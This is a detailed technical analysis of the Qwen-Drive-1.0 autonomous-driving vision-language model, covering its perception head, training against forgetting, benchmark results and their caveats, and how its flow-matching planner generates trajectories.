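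Other evidence is less favourable to pretrained features. *Which Pretraining Paradigm Better Serves Spatial Intelligence?* (2026) found that depth maps predicted from frozen VLM features had the right overall layout but blurred object edges and small changes in distance. Features from video-generation models preserved both better. Blurred edges would be a particular problem for driving, where the strictest detection limit allows an error of only half a metre.

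The OpenScene results complicate the Qwen team's conclusion. There, the head trained on both datasets reached 40.57 mAP with the shared model frozen, about 93% of the 43.45 it reached after joint training. OpenScene supplies more than 95% of the training moments, so a plausible explanation is that a head with enough examples learns to decode most of what the frozen features contain, and that the 28,000 moments from nuScenes were too few.

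If so, the low nuScenes score reflects how hard the 3D information is to extract more than how much of it is there. This is harder to settle because the head is large. A network with about 250 million parameters and 600,000 examples can learn a lot about 3D scenes by itself, so the underlying features don't account for all of its success. A common check is to vary the size of the probe and see whether the results hold, as in the comparison with video-generation models, where the ranking stayed stable. The Qwen team reports no such check.

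The head takes features directly from the vision encoder as well as from the language model. A good score therefore shows that the two together provide enough 3D information, but not that the language model does so alone. This matters because the planner has access only to the language model.

### Why occupancy is weaker

The fully trained system scores 19.82 mIoU for occupancy on nuScenes, against 25.72 for the three-task BEVFormerV2 detector with the same encoder. Even the ResNet-50 version of that detector scores higher, at 23.39. The Qwen system also scores lower on RayIoU, at 37.02 against 43.89 for the detector. RayIoU is calculated by following lines outward from the sensor position and checking the first occupied voxel that each one meets.

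Zhou, Zhao and colleagues blame the OpenScene labels for the weak occupancy results. People annotated the classes in nuScenes, but an automatic process built the OpenScene voxels by combining many lidar scans. Small errors in aligning the scans leave artefacts, including voxels that float above the road. When the head was trained with this data added and the shared model frozen, its occupancy score on nuScenes fell from 20.21 to 14.83. Joint training reversed most of that drop but barely changed the occupancy score on OpenScene, although the scores for objects and maps improved there.

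This explanation covers only part of the gap, because the head trained on nuScenes alone never used an OpenScene label and still scored only 20.21. The rest may be due to its shared model being frozen. Testing this would require training the head and the shared model together on nuScenes alone, and the team published no such run.

Noisy labels also distort the test results. In one OpenScene example the team selected, the label contains floating voxels above the road, while the model predicts a clean surface. The prediction is better than the label, but the difference still counts as an error. The example is encouraging, but the team does not say how often this happens.

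Liu and colleagues report that DrivePI, a system based on a language model, beat the specialist occupancy model FB-OCC by 10.3 points of RayIoU. But DrivePI measures distances with lidar, while Qwen-Drive-1.0 has to estimate them from images.

### How far the comparison reaches

The Qwen system's two-point lead in detection may partly reflect its extra training data, since it was trained on both datasets and its rivals on nuScenes alone. The extra data lowered the nuScenes score when the shared model was frozen, but the 607,000 additional moments may well have helped once the whole network was trained. There is no outside comparison on OpenScene, because the rebuilt detectors learn a separate vector for each of the six nuScenes cameras and cannot accept OpenScene's eight.

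The rival models are also simpler than their published versions. All use input from a single moment, and the team's BEVFormerV2 omits one of the original decoders and its losses. On nuScenes, *Object Concepts Emerge from Motion* (2026) reports between 42 and 49 mAP for BEVFormerV2 with about three times as many pixels per image and encoders of various sizes. *Percept-WAM* (2025) reports 58.9 for another driving model built on a VLM.

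These numbers cannot be compared with the 43.95 of Qwen-Drive-1.0, because the merged classes change the task. A detector no longer loses points for confusing a truck with a bus, and rare classes such as construction vehicles no longer count separately in the average. The team also changed the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in position, size, direction, speed and attributes such as whether a car is parked. The merged labels contain no attributes, so the team set that error to zero for every method. Qwen-Drive-1.0's NDS of 42.83 is the highest among the methods the team tested, but it is not directly comparable with published rankings.

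### Cameras outside the training data

The head takes each camera's position and lens properties from the calibration data instead of using a learned vector for each camera, so in principle it can work on a car with a different camera layout. To test this, the team ran the model without further training on images from Waymo's eight-camera cars and from the six-camera cars in NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset, after correcting the lens distortion. The perception training had included neither layout.

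In the published examples, the boxes look plausible in the camera images and agree with the view from above, and the road surfaces are coherent. Neither dataset has matching 3D labels, so the team could not calculate a score, and it says the pictures do not establish reliable accuracy. A box can look right in an image while its distance is off by several metres, because a larger object farther away can have almost the same outline as a smaller, closer one.

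In the only test of transfer to a new camera layout, a head that the team trained on nuScenes alone, with the shared model frozen, scored 16.14 mAP on OpenScene's eight cameras, down from 35.60 on nuScenes. Other differences between the datasets, such as labelling habits, contributed to the drop, and a model trained on two layouts should adapt better than a model trained on one. Still, a manufacturer with its own camera layout will probably need to collect labelled data from its own cars, as the team recommends.

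### No direct connection to the planner

The planner doesn't use the perception head's output. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* describes the planner as getting camera information only through the language model's keys and values, so a developer can remove the perception head without changing the trajectory.

The head can affect driving only through training, during which its errors helped shape the shared model's weights. The team found at most a small benefit for planning. *Towards Zero-Shot Transfer Across Embodiments For Driving VLAs* (2026) describes a bird's-eye-view head that other developers use only in training. It helps a driving model learn about space, and the developers remove it before the model is used, so it adds no computation in the car.

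The separation also limits what an engineer can learn from the head after a mistake. If the car plans a path through a cyclist and the head shows no cyclist, the shared features may have missed the cyclist. If the head does show the cyclist, the planner may have failed to extract that information from the features, or the cyclist may have been outside the planner's three forward camera views. An engineer could still use the head as a safety check by rejecting any trajectory that runs through occupied space. This would catch some errors, but the head and the planner share a vision encoder, so both could miss an object that the encoder fails to register.

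## How the language model learned driving while keeping its general skills

The perception head and the planner both depend on the shared VLM, which the team trained for driving in the second of four stages. The VLM had to learn to answer questions about traffic and make 3D information easier to extract, while avoiding catastrophic forgetting of its general skills.

### How forgetting happens

Training changes a network in small steps. For each batch of examples, an algorithm calculates how each weight contributed to the error and shifts the weight to reduce it. If all the examples show roads, the error measures only how well the network handles roads. A weight that helps the network recognise lane markings may also help it read charts. Training will adjust that weight to suit the lane markings, even if this makes the network worse at reading charts.

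Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this damage in driving models in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*. For their test, they selected 1,000 images with rare content, such as geese or a police officer on the road, from existing driving datasets. A judge model then checked whether each driving model's description mentioned the important objects, and gave half a point for a vague mention. They also found that ReCogDrive, a driving model built on the general model InternVL3-8B, overlooked kerbs and rocks that InternVL3-8B had recognised, and planned unsafe paths as a result.

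Forgetting was severe when developers retrained all of a model's weights and the test scenes differed from the training scenes. Freezing some layers, or training only a small set of added weights, reduced forgetting but weakened results on the driving tasks. Models trained on one dataset also retained less than models trained on the same amount of data from many sources.

The Qwen team retrained the whole VLM and its vision encoder, the approach that Mao and colleagues found most harmful, and relied on the choice of data to limit the damage. *Actions as Language* (2025), a paper on robot models, says that the most common effective remedy is to mix in general data, but that finding a good ratio of general to specialised data takes many training runs. The Qwen team published only one ratio and no comparison with others.

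### Two kinds of loss in every batch

Stage 2 starts with the original Qwen3.5-4B and the perception head that the team had already trained in stage 1. Every batch contains some samples with 3D labels and some with written answers. The 3D samples use the perception loss described above, while the written answers use the standard loss for language models:

$$L_{ntp} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

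Here $x$ stands for the images and the question, $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the reference answer, and $p$ is the probability that the VLM gives to the correct next token. If an answer has two tokens and the VLM gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 = 0.91. If training raises both probabilities to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.21.

Training uses the same formula to measure error on driving questions and general questions, and adds both to one total. If a change improves driving answers but worsens answers about charts, the extra chart error counts against it.

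The perception head's learning rate is 20 times the VLM's. The team chose this so that the new module could adapt quickly. The VLM's lower rate may also have limited forgetting.

The mixture contained 1.54 million examples. The team then repeated the written examples two to three times and the 3D examples more often, which changed the proportions:

| Type of data | Share before repetition | Share after repetition |
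|---|---|---|
| Driving images with text | 64.3% | 56.3% |
| General images with text | 26.0% | 31.0% |
| 3D perception | 9.7% | 12.7% |

These shares imply that the average general example appeared about 1.4 times as often as the average driving example. General material made up more than a third of all training on text. The team doesn't list the general datasets, so other developers can't reproduce the mixture or check how closely it resembles the general tests.

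### From 24 datasets to one format

Most of the driving text comes from 24 public datasets, which cover subjects such as road works, accidents and unusual hazards. Their formats differ widely, and templates or automatic pipelines produced many of the answers. A model trained on such text can reproduce its quirks. When the team asked Alpamayo-1.5 which lane the car was in, it produced a code made up of a camera name and pixel coordinates, the format the DriveLM dataset uses for objects. UniDriveVLA's explanation for a distance estimate referred to "the original GPT answer", a phrase that probably came from its training data.

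To avoid such quirks, the team used Qwen3.5-Plus, another of Alibaba's models, to rewrite every question and answer in a common conversational style. The team turned most multiple-choice questions into open ones but kept some so that the model would still learn to choose from a list. It also rescaled the coordinates of objects in the images to a range from 0 to 1,000, so that the middle of an image is at 500 whatever the image's size. Finally, it inserted the view and frame tags and changed the wording of the questions to match.

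A second model, Qwen3.5-Flash, compared each rewritten answer with the original annotation. The team kept only the answers that agreed, which reduced 5.53 million samples to 3.09 million. This filter can detect rewrites that changed the meaning, but not rewrites that accurately repeated a wrong annotation. It would probably also discard answers in which Qwen3.5-Plus corrected a mistake in the annotation. The team doesn't report why 44% of the samples failed.

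The remaining data still exceeded the stage 2 budget, so the team took about 20% of each dataset, roughly 620,000 samples in total, while preserving the balance of tasks and question types.

The rewriting may also have reduced forgetting. Qwen3.5-4B's own answers are probably closer in style to those of a related Qwen model than to template answers, so learning the rewritten answers should require smaller changes to the weights. The team did not test this by training a model on the original wording for comparison.

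### Data the team made itself

The mixture contained about 990,000 driving examples with text. If 620,000 came from the public datasets, about 370,000 came from the team's own data. Much of that data is probably short written reasons for driving decisions, which the planner can later use as input.

The team also made an exercise that teaches the model to work out from the images alone how the camera views fit together. It shuffles the images from around the car and removes their view tags, and the model has to identify the front view and list the others clockwise. For example, a truck cut off at the right edge of one image may continue at the left edge of another, which indicates that the two views are adjacent. The exercise needs no human labels because the team already knows the correct order.

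Another 30,000 examples come from Alibaba's own recordings of roads in China and cover traffic lights and 3D objects. For the 3D questions, the prompt gives the camera's position and direction as text, and the answer contains boxes in global coordinates.

In one published test case, the model had to give the position and type of every traffic signal, the direction it faces and whether it controls the current junction. The last item matters most for driving, since a green light for a side road doesn't give the car permission to go. The model located twelve signals and classed one as unlit.

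### Answers to driving questions

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues considered many existing driving tests unreliable. Some have reference answers that nobody could infer from the images, and others reward wording similar to the reference answer rather than correct meaning. They selected five public benchmarks and added two of their own, one on Chinese driving decisions and another, PAI-AV-CoC, on written reasons for driving decisions.

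Qwen-Drive-1.0 averages 69.43 on the public benchmarks, compared with 63.52 for the original Qwen3.5-4B and 60.32 for MiMo-Embodied-7B, the best of the other driving and robotics models. The average includes six scores because WaymoQA is counted twice, once for all its questions and once for its safety questions.

The gain looks different when we separate the benchmarks by whether they are listed as training sources. The training mixture included questions from the training splits of LingoQA, SURDS and WaymoQA. These splits don't contain the test questions, but they have the same types of question, similar images and the same labelling conventions. The other two benchmarks, VLADBench and Ego3D-Bench, are not on the team's list of training sources.

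| Test | Training split in the mixture | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen-Drive-1.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingoQA | Yes | 70.40 | 77.80 | +7.40 |
| SURDS | Yes | 52.95 | 66.13 | +13.18 |
| WaymoQA, all questions | Yes | 67.10 | 74.47 | +7.37 |
| WaymoQA, safety questions | Yes | 62.46 | 70.70 | +8.24 |
| VLADBench | Not listed | 65.38 | 66.52 | +1.14 |
| Ego3D-Bench, accuracy | Not listed | 62.82 | 60.98 | -1.84 |
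| Ego3D-Bench, distance error (lower is better) | Not listed | 13.17 m | 7.78 m | -5.39 m |
| Chinese driving decisions | No comparable data, according to the team | 59.00 | 71.00 | +12.00 |

The four scores from benchmarks in the training mixture rose by nine points on average, while VLADBench and Ego3D-Bench accuracy fell slightly on average. The whole gain in the headline average therefore comes from benchmarks whose training questions the model was trained on.

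Such practice can still teach a real skill. *CoVLM-Bench* (2026) tests driving questions that require an additional image from a roadside camera. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on the benchmark's own questions raised its score from 24.7% to 39.6%, while training it on planning raised the score only to 25.8%. The model trained on the questions scored 14.2% without the roadside image, so it had learned to use the image and not just the format of the answers. The Qwen team published no equivalent test with missing images.

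Driving data can teach a model to distinguish parked vehicles from those that have only stopped in traffic. One LingoQA question asks how many parked vehicles are visible at the end of a short sequence, and the correct answer is none. Qwen3.5-4B counted a bus and a truck that had stopped in traffic, while Qwen-Drive-1.0 answered correctly.

### Distances and decisions

The fall in distance error on Ego3D-Bench is more interesting because that benchmark was not on the training list. The error is measured as root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors extra weight. Ten estimates that are each wrong by 5 metres give a result of 5 metres, but if one is wrong by 40 metres instead, the result rises to 13.5 metres. Much of the improvement could therefore come from fewer very large errors rather than from more precise estimates in general.

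Zhou, Zhao and colleagues think the model estimates distances roughly, using objects of familiar size and spacing, such as parked cars and lane markings. They don't attribute the gain to precise geometry in the VLM. In their example, the model estimates the distance between two parked cars as 22 metres, and the correct value is 22.93 metres.

The model's written steps don't support that answer, however. It estimates that the street is 6 to 8 metres wide and that the cars are 10 to 15 metres or more apart along it. Even with the highest of these numbers, the straight-line distance between the cars is only 17 metres. The model seems to have added the two distances, which is the wrong calculation, and then rounded up. Two rival models answered 15 metres, which is less accurate but fits these estimates better.

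The Chinese test is the best evidence that driving knowledge carried over to new material. Human experts annotated the correct decisions, and the model has to answer in Chinese. All the published scores are multiples of half a point, which would fit a test of 200 questions. If so, Qwen-Drive-1.0 answered 24 more questions correctly than Qwen3.5-4B, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But the test is private, so nobody outside the team can check how different it is from the training data.

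A high score on decisions also doesn't show that a model has understood the scene. In *Can MLLMs Reason over Surround-View Driving Videos?*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on videos from six cameras around a car. Three driving and robotics models scored above 95 on questions about what the car should do, but driving and robotics models averaged only 28 to 34 on questions about how the car and other road users were moving. The researchers conclude that the models rely on general driving habits. For example, slowing down near a junction is usually right, whatever the other cars are doing.

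In the same test, the driving and robotics models scored 45.7 to 54.4 overall, well below GPT-5.5 at 80.1 and humans at 88.5. In the Qwen team's results, the original Qwen3.5-4B also had a higher driving average than every specialised rival. Much of Qwen-Drive-1.0's lead over those rivals therefore comes from the general model it started with.

### The judge and the unreadable answers

LingoQA answers are free-form text, so another model has to grade them. The team found the benchmark's official judge lenient and inconsistent, and replaced it with Alibaba's Qwen-Plus. This creates a possible conflict of interest, because Qwen models also rewrote and filtered the training answers, and a judge model may give higher scores to answers in its own style.

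The bias is unlikely to explain the improvement over Qwen3.5-4B, which belongs to the same family. It could affect the comparison with outside models, but MiMo-Embodied still scored 72.0 with this judge, slightly more than Qwen3.5-4B. Qwen-Drive-1.0 scores 79.4 with the official judge, higher than with the team's own. *GeoVLDrive* (2026) reports 68.6 with the official judge for a driving model about half the size. The Qwen team did not publish scores from the official judge for the rivals it tested. Mao and colleagues also used a Qwen judge for their main results, but compared it with judges from Google and OpenAI.

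Qwen's model card lists LingoQA scores of 74.4 for Qwen3.5-4B and 80.4 for the larger Qwen3.5-9B. The card doesn't name the judge, so these scores may not be comparable with the team's. They still suggest that using a larger general model can raise the score about as much as training a small one on driving.

Unreadable answers distort the comparison with rivals more than the judge does. If the software could not extract an answer in the required format, the team counted the result as zero. InternVL3.5-8B averages 23.24 on five tests of spatial skills, against 53.96 for Qwen-Drive-1.0, but three of its five scores are zero for this reason. On the two tests where both models gave readable answers, InternVL3.5-8B averages 58.1 and Qwen-Drive-1.0 averages 63.7, which reduces the lead from about 31 points to less than six.

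Following a format is useful in a car because other software has to read the output, but a zero for a misplaced bracket is weak evidence that a model doesn't understand space. Alpamayo-1.5 scores 9.13 on VLADBench, below the roughly 14 that random guesses among seven options would average. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that its poor results on written driving reasons may reflect format problems rather than weak reasoning.

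### What remained of the general skills

The team tested general ability on fourteen public benchmarks, one of them in two versions, for a total of fifteen scores. The average of the ten scores for knowledge and recognition fell from 67.40 to 66.41, while the average of the five for spatial skills rose from 52.99 to 53.96. The average of all fifteen fell by about a third of a point.

These averages combine larger changes in both directions. Ten of the fifteen scores fell and five rose, and seven changed by more than two points:

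| Test | Main skill | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen-Drive-1.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODinW13 | Finding objects in varied images | 40.78 | 45.87 | +5.09 |
| EmbSpatial | Spatial relations between objects | 75.99 | 78.85 | +2.86 |
| RealWorldQA | Questions about everyday photographs | 76.34 | 78.95 | +2.61 |
| ERQA | Reasoning for robots | 46.25 | 48.50 | +2.25 |
| MMMU-Pro, standard version | University-level questions | 64.86 | 62.72 | -2.14 |
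| RefSpatial | Locating a described place | 54.51 | 50.78 | -3.73 |
| CountQA | Counting objects | 35.86 | 31.74 | -4.12 |

Most of the gains are in skills also used in driving data, such as finding objects and judging where they are. Academic knowledge and counting declined, with counting losing 11% of its original score. We would expect this pattern from mild forgetting. Weaker counting would have little effect on the model's driving results because the team avoided driving benchmarks that depend on details such as the exact number of pedestrians.

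General skills can directly help with driving. In one published case, the model was asked about a dashed yellow line on a Chinese expressway. It read the characters painted on the road, which mean "dedicated lane", and used them to choose the right answer. According to the team, all eight rival models it tried on this question got it wrong.

According to Hugging Face's copy of the model card, there was "no evident catastrophic forgetting". The scores support this for the settings the team used, which differ from the ones Qwen recommends. The team made every model choose the most probable token at each step, with no penalty for repetition. Qwen recommends more random sampling and, for general tasks, a penalty that discourages repetition. Qwen3.5-4B writes out a long chain of thought by default, and the team doesn't say whether it left this on.

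The test settings seem to affect the scores. The original model's published scores are 54.0 on ERQA, 81.3 on EmbSpatial and 79.5 on RealWorldQA, all higher than its scores in the team's test and higher than those of Qwen-Drive-1.0. The driving model might also do better with the recommended settings. The comparison is fair because the team tested both models under the same conditions, but it doesn't measure how much of the original model's best performance the driving model kept. The settings may also have hurt some rival models. On the question about parked vehicles, MiMo-Embodied repeated the same self-correction for about 4,000 characters before it gave a wrong answer.

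The team trained no version without general data, so there is no direct measure of how much the 31% share helped keep the loss of general skills small. The order of training probably mattered as well, because the VLM is frozen in stages 3 and 4 and training the planner therefore cannot cause further forgetting.

The finished UniDriveVLA model scores almost 20 points below the original Qwen3-VL on both RealWorldQA and MMStar, according to Li and colleagues. The Qwen team tested an earlier version, saved after the training on questions but before the training on planning. It scored 68.10 on RealWorldQA and 64.07 on MMStar, almost the same as Qwen3-VL. The two teams' test settings may differ, but the gap between the two versions is large enough that most of the forgetting probably happened in the later stages. If so, general data protected UniDriveVLA's existing skills well at first, and freezing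 the VLM afterwards might have preserved them.

### Whether better answers led to better plans

The team also tested whether stage 2 helped the planner. It compared three versions of the VLM: the original Qwen3.5-4B, one trained only on the written questions and answers, and one trained on the complete mixture with 3D data. It trained a new Planning Expert for each version, making 15 passes through the same recordings from Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset. The team scored the planned paths with the Rater Feedback Score (RFS), which runs from 0 to 10 and is based on human ratings of similar paths.

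| Training of the VLM | Driving questions | Written driving reasons | General questions | Planning (RFS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3.5-4B) | 63.52 | 2.58 | 62.60 | 7.88 |
| Text only | 70.07 | 40.97 | 63.18 | 7.91 |
| Text and 3D | 69.43 | 41.26 | 62.26 | 7.96 |

The 3D task slightly lowered the language scores. With text alone, the general average rose slightly above the original model's. It fell below that level only when the team added the 3D data, which also lowered the average for driving questions by 0.64. This gives a little support to Li and colleagues' argument that perception and language interfere when they share weights, but the effect is far smaller than in their own experiment. The scores for written driving reasons are consistent with a test of 349 examples, so the difference between the last two versions would be a single answer.

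The planning scores rise in the order the team would hope for, but by only 0.03 and 0.05 points on a ten-point scale. The test probably used 479 rated scenes, the number the team later used for reinforcement learning. If the difference between two planners' scores has a standard deviation of one point across scenes, the average difference would have a standard error of about 0.05, the size of the larger gain. Even the total gain of 0.08 would be less than two standard errors. Scores would also vary between training runs with different random starting values, and the team reports only one run of each version.

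These results suggest that neither the driving questions nor the 3D task noticeably harmed planning, but they don't show that either one helped.

Training on text raised the score for written driving reasons about sixteenfold but barely changed the planner's score. Either the planner needs little of what the VLM learned in stage 2, or this test is not sensitive enough to show the benefit. Some evidence supports the second explanation. The released SFT planner was trained on recordings from three other sources as well as Waymo's, yet it scores 7.95 on the same scenes, no better than the 7.96 of the version trained on Waymo data alone.

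A more sensitive test might find a connection. Liu, Peng and colleagues report that specialised models that answered questions about surround-view videos better also tended to drive better in the AlpaSim simulator. But those models differ in many other ways, so the correlation doesn't show that better answers cause better driving. Testing that would require running the Qwen team's three planners in a closed-loop simulator, and the team published no such comparison.

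## How the Planning Expert generates a trajectory

The Planning Expert turns the keys and values stored in the VLM into a path of 50 waypoints. It starts from random numbers and adjusts them step by step towards a plausible path, so different starting numbers can lead to different paths for the same scene. The team trained it by imitation in stage 3, with the vision encoder and language model frozen.

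### Why one average path is not enough

Suppose a fallen branch lies in the middle of a wide lane. In similar recordings, half the drivers pass it 1.5 metres to the left and half 1.5 metres to the right. A network that outputs a single path and is trained to minimise the squared distance from the recorded paths has the lowest average error when it drives straight into the branch. Its squared error is always 2.25, whereas passing on the left would give an error of zero half the time and 9 the other half, or 4.5 on average.

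*Autoregressive End-to-End Planning with Time-Invariant Spatial Alignment and Multi-Objective Policy Refinement* (2025) describes this averaging as a fundamental limitation of all planners that predict a path by regression. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the example of an unprotected turn, where a driver may wait, creep forward or go. The average of waiting and going could leave the car halfway across the oncoming lane.

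A generative planner can instead learn to pass the branch on the left in about half of its samples and on the right in the rest. But as the survey points out, this helps only if something favours the safe paths. The Planning Expert returns its candidate paths without scores, and imitation alone doesn't teach it which are safer.

The network may also fail to produce varied paths. Each recording shows only one outcome, so a network that can tell the training scenes apart can learn one path for each and ignore the random numbers. *FlowR2A* (2026) argues that this happens when developers train a plain generative planner on one recorded path per scene, causing the samples to converge on a single path. It proposes training on many possible paths per scene, each with a reward.

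The Qwen team used one recorded path per scene, and although the Planning Expert can represent several manoeuvres, it mostly produces small variations on one. On held-out drives from NVIDIA's PAI-AV dataset, its six candidate paths are on average 0.42 metres from the recorded path over three seconds, and the closest is 0.39 metres away. For NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, the corresponding distances are 0.36 and 0.17 metres.

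### How the scene reaches the planner

The Planning Expert is a diffusion transformer, a transformer that turns noise into data. It has 32 layers and about 1.1 billion parameters. Hugging Face lists 2.1 GB of weights for each of the two released versions, about a quarter of the VLM's size. Each waypoint has its own token, a vector of 1,024 numbers that combines the noisy waypoint with an encoding of the car's past path.

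Each of the eight sets of keys and values from the VLM's softmax layers feeds four consecutive layers of the 32-layer planner. In every layer, the planner combines the stored keys and values with those of its own trajectory tokens, then compares each waypoint's query with all the keys. The waypoint four seconds ahead can therefore draw on the image patches that show a stop line, the words of the prompt and the other waypoints in one step. The stored keys also encode each token's position in the sequence, so the planner receives the order of the images as well as their content.

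*DriveWLA* (2026), a newer driving model that also has a frozen VLM, passes only the output of the VLM's final layer through an additional adapter network. Qwen's planner has access to eight layers of the language model. This could matter for judging distances, since in the probe of Qwen3-VL mentioned earlier, depth was much easier to extract from an early layer than from a late one. The Qwen team did not publish a comparison showing which layers its planner needs.

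The navigation command, the car's current motion and the flow time (a number indicating how far the generation has progressed) also enter through layer normalisation. Ordinary layer normalisation brings the numbers in each token's vector to a common average and spread, then multiplies and shifts them by learned constants. In the planner's adaptive version, the multipliers and shifts depend on these three inputs. Changing the command from "straight" to "left" therefore affects how every layer processes every waypoint.

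Much of this design comes from robotics. The robot model *π0.5* (2025) has a similar action module, which also attends to the VLM without the VLM attending to it, and receives the flow time through adaptive normalisation in each layer. Its predecessor, *π0* (2024), mixed the flow time into the noisy action before the first layer.

The one-way connection saves computation. The VLM's keys and values don't depend on the noisy waypoints, so the car computes them once and reuses them for every generation step and every candidate path. In direct planning, six candidates with ten steps each require 60 passes through the planner but only one through the much larger VLM.

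### From noise to a path

Before training, the team divides the distance ahead by 165 metres, the distance to the side by 25 metres and the heading by a quarter turn (π/2 radians). This brings all three to roughly the same range as the noise. A car that covers 165 metres in five seconds averages about 119 km/h, so the scaled forward distance stays between 0 and 1 in nearly all normal driving.

The different scales also make sideways errors count more than forward ones in training. A one-metre error becomes 0.04 if it is sideways but only 0.006 if it is forward, so after squaring, the sideways error counts about 44 times as much. This is sensible for driving, where one metre to the side can put the car in another lane.

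The planner learns by flow matching, a method that Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, introduced for generating images and other data. Training starts with a recorded path $\tau_1$ and a set of random numbers $\tau_0$ of the same size, and draws a straight line between them:

$$\tau_t = (1 - t)\,\tau_0 + t\,\tau_1$$

Here $t$ is the flow time, which is separate from the five seconds of driving. The state $\tau_t$ is pure noise at $t = 0$ and the recorded path at $t = 1$. In between, all 50 waypoints are partly noise. The state moves along this line at a constant velocity of $\tau_1 - \tau_0$. If the network can predict this velocity from the noisy state and the scene, it can start from fresh noise and follow the predicted velocity to a new path.

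The network again learns an average, because many lines from noise to data pass through the same state and training pushes its prediction towards their average velocity. Here, however, the averaging does no harm. In the scene with the branch, the noise at $t = 0$ contains no information about the side, so the best prediction is the average path. After a few steps, the state of one sample lies slightly to the left. Paths on the left are now more likely to have led there, so the next prediction shifts further left and the sample ends up on that side, while another sample ends up on the right.

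Lipman and colleagues proved that a flow with these average velocities generates the correct distribution. Nobody can compute the average velocities directly, but they also proved that training on the velocity of each individual line changes the network's weights, on average, in the same way as training on the average velocities would.

### Predicting the end of the line

Many flow-matching models output the velocity directly. The Planning Expert outputs an estimate of the clean path, $\hat\tau_1$, and the velocity follows from it:

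$$v = \frac{\hat\tau_1 - \tau_t}{1 - t}$$

The numerator is the distance still to cover, and the denominator is the flow time that remains.

*Qwen-Drive-1.0* says this choice makes the planner less sensitive to sensor noise in recordings from different datasets. That reason isn't convincing by itself, because if a recorded position is off by five centimetres, the same error enters both the clean path and the velocity $\tau_1 - \tau_0$.

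Li and He (2025), in *Back to Basics*, offer a better argument for predicting clean data. Realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixels, while noise can be any combination. A network that predicts noise, or a velocity that contains noise, therefore has to preserve all the random detail, while one that predicts the clean image can discard it. They tested this by embedding two-dimensional data in spaces with more and more dimensions and training small networks in each. The networks that predicted noise or velocity struggled at 16 dimensions and failed completely at 512, while the one that predicted clean data still worked.

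Like the pixels of an image, the 150 numbers in a trajectory depend on one another. A car cannot jump sideways, so its speed and steering determine most of those numbers. But the argument is weaker for trajectories than for images, because a planner with 1,024 numbers per token can easily represent the three noise values of each waypoint.

Experiments with motion support the team's choice more directly. *FlowHOI* (2026) compared the two methods on movements of hands holding objects and found that velocity prediction produced visible jitter, while predicting the clean motion gave smooth paths. *Future-Aware Flow Planning for Safe UAV Target Following* (2026) found that a drone planner followed its target more accurately when it predicted the clean trajectory, especially in conditions unlike its training data.

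Near the end of the line, this choice magnifies any error in the predicted path because it requires dividing by a small $1 - t$. *Rethinking the design space of Vanilla Pixel Diffusion Transformers* (2026) therefore recommends predicting velocity as far as a network can do so accurately, and predicting clean data for the rest. DriveWLA predicts velocity throughout. The Qwen team did not publish a comparison of these options for its own planner.

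### One waypoint, worked through

Take a waypoint that the human driver reached 33 metres ahead. After division by 165, its forward coordinate is 0.2. Suppose the random starting value is -0.5, which corresponds to a point 82.5 metres behind the car, and the flow time is 0.4. The state is then

$$0.6 \times (-0.5) + 0.4 \times 0.2 = -0.22$$

and the correct velocity is $0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.7$.

The network receives the state of -0.22, along with the other noisy coordinates and the scene, and predicts an endpoint of 0.23. That is about 38 metres ahead, 5 metres too far. The implied velocity is

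$$\frac{0.23 - (-0.22)}{1 - 0.4} = 0.75$$

In training, the loss for this coordinate is the squared difference between the two velocities, $(0.75 - 0.7)^2 = 0.0025$.

When the planner generates a path, it has no recorded answer and simply follows its predicted velocity for a short time. It uses ten steps of Euler's method, each covering a tenth of the flow time. In this example, one step moves the coordinate to

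$$-0.22 + 0.1 \times 0.75 = -0.145$$

On the exact line the state would be at -0.15, so the 5-metre error in the endpoint has so far moved it by only 0.005, or 0.8 metres. At $t = 0.5$ the network makes a new prediction from a less noisy state and can correct the error.

Ten steps are few for a generative model. *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that planners based on diffusion, an older method of removing noise, often need many steps, or a shortened procedure to run in real time, while flow matching can work with only a few. If the network predicted the same endpoint at every step, the state would move in a straight line and a single step would reach that endpoint. In practice the predictions change along the way, as they do when a sample settles on one side of the branch, so the path bends and the model needs several steps to follow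 it.

### Why late errors count more

An endpoint error has a larger effect on the velocity as $t$ approaches 1. Li and He show that the velocity loss is equal to the squared endpoint error multiplied by $1/(1-t)^2$. For the error of 0.03 in the example, this gives:

| Flow time $t$ | Velocity error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.0009 |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
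| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 3.00 | 9 |

The team caps the flow time $t$ at 0.9, which keeps the weight at or below 100. Without this cap, a few examples with flow times very close to 1 could dominate training.

Training uses flow times drawn from a Beta(1.5, 1) distribution, in which values near 1 are the most likely, and caps them at 0.9. About 15% of the training examples therefore have a flow time of exactly 0.9. If endpoint errors were equally large at all flow times, those examples would contribute more than half of the loss. Their real share is probably smaller because the path is easier to predict when less noise remains.

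The two robot models, *π0* and *π0.5*, instead use a mirrored version of the same distribution, so they train mostly on very noisy states. The Qwen team doesn't explain its preference for late flow times, but the way the planner generates trajectories suggests a possible reason. Its ten steps start at flow times 0, 0.1 and so on up to 0.9. In the last step, the planner divides the distance to the predicted endpoint by 0.1 to get the velocity, then multiplies the velocity by 0.1 to take the step, so the state lands exactly on that endpoint. The final trajectory is therefore the network's prediction at $t = 0.9$, the flow time it trained on most.

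The last step also removes some variety. At $t = 0.9$, the noise in each forward coordinate still has a standard deviation of 0.1, or 16.5 metres. The network can filter out much of this noise by combining all 50 waypoints, but it cannot distinguish plans that differ only slightly, so it outputs roughly their average.

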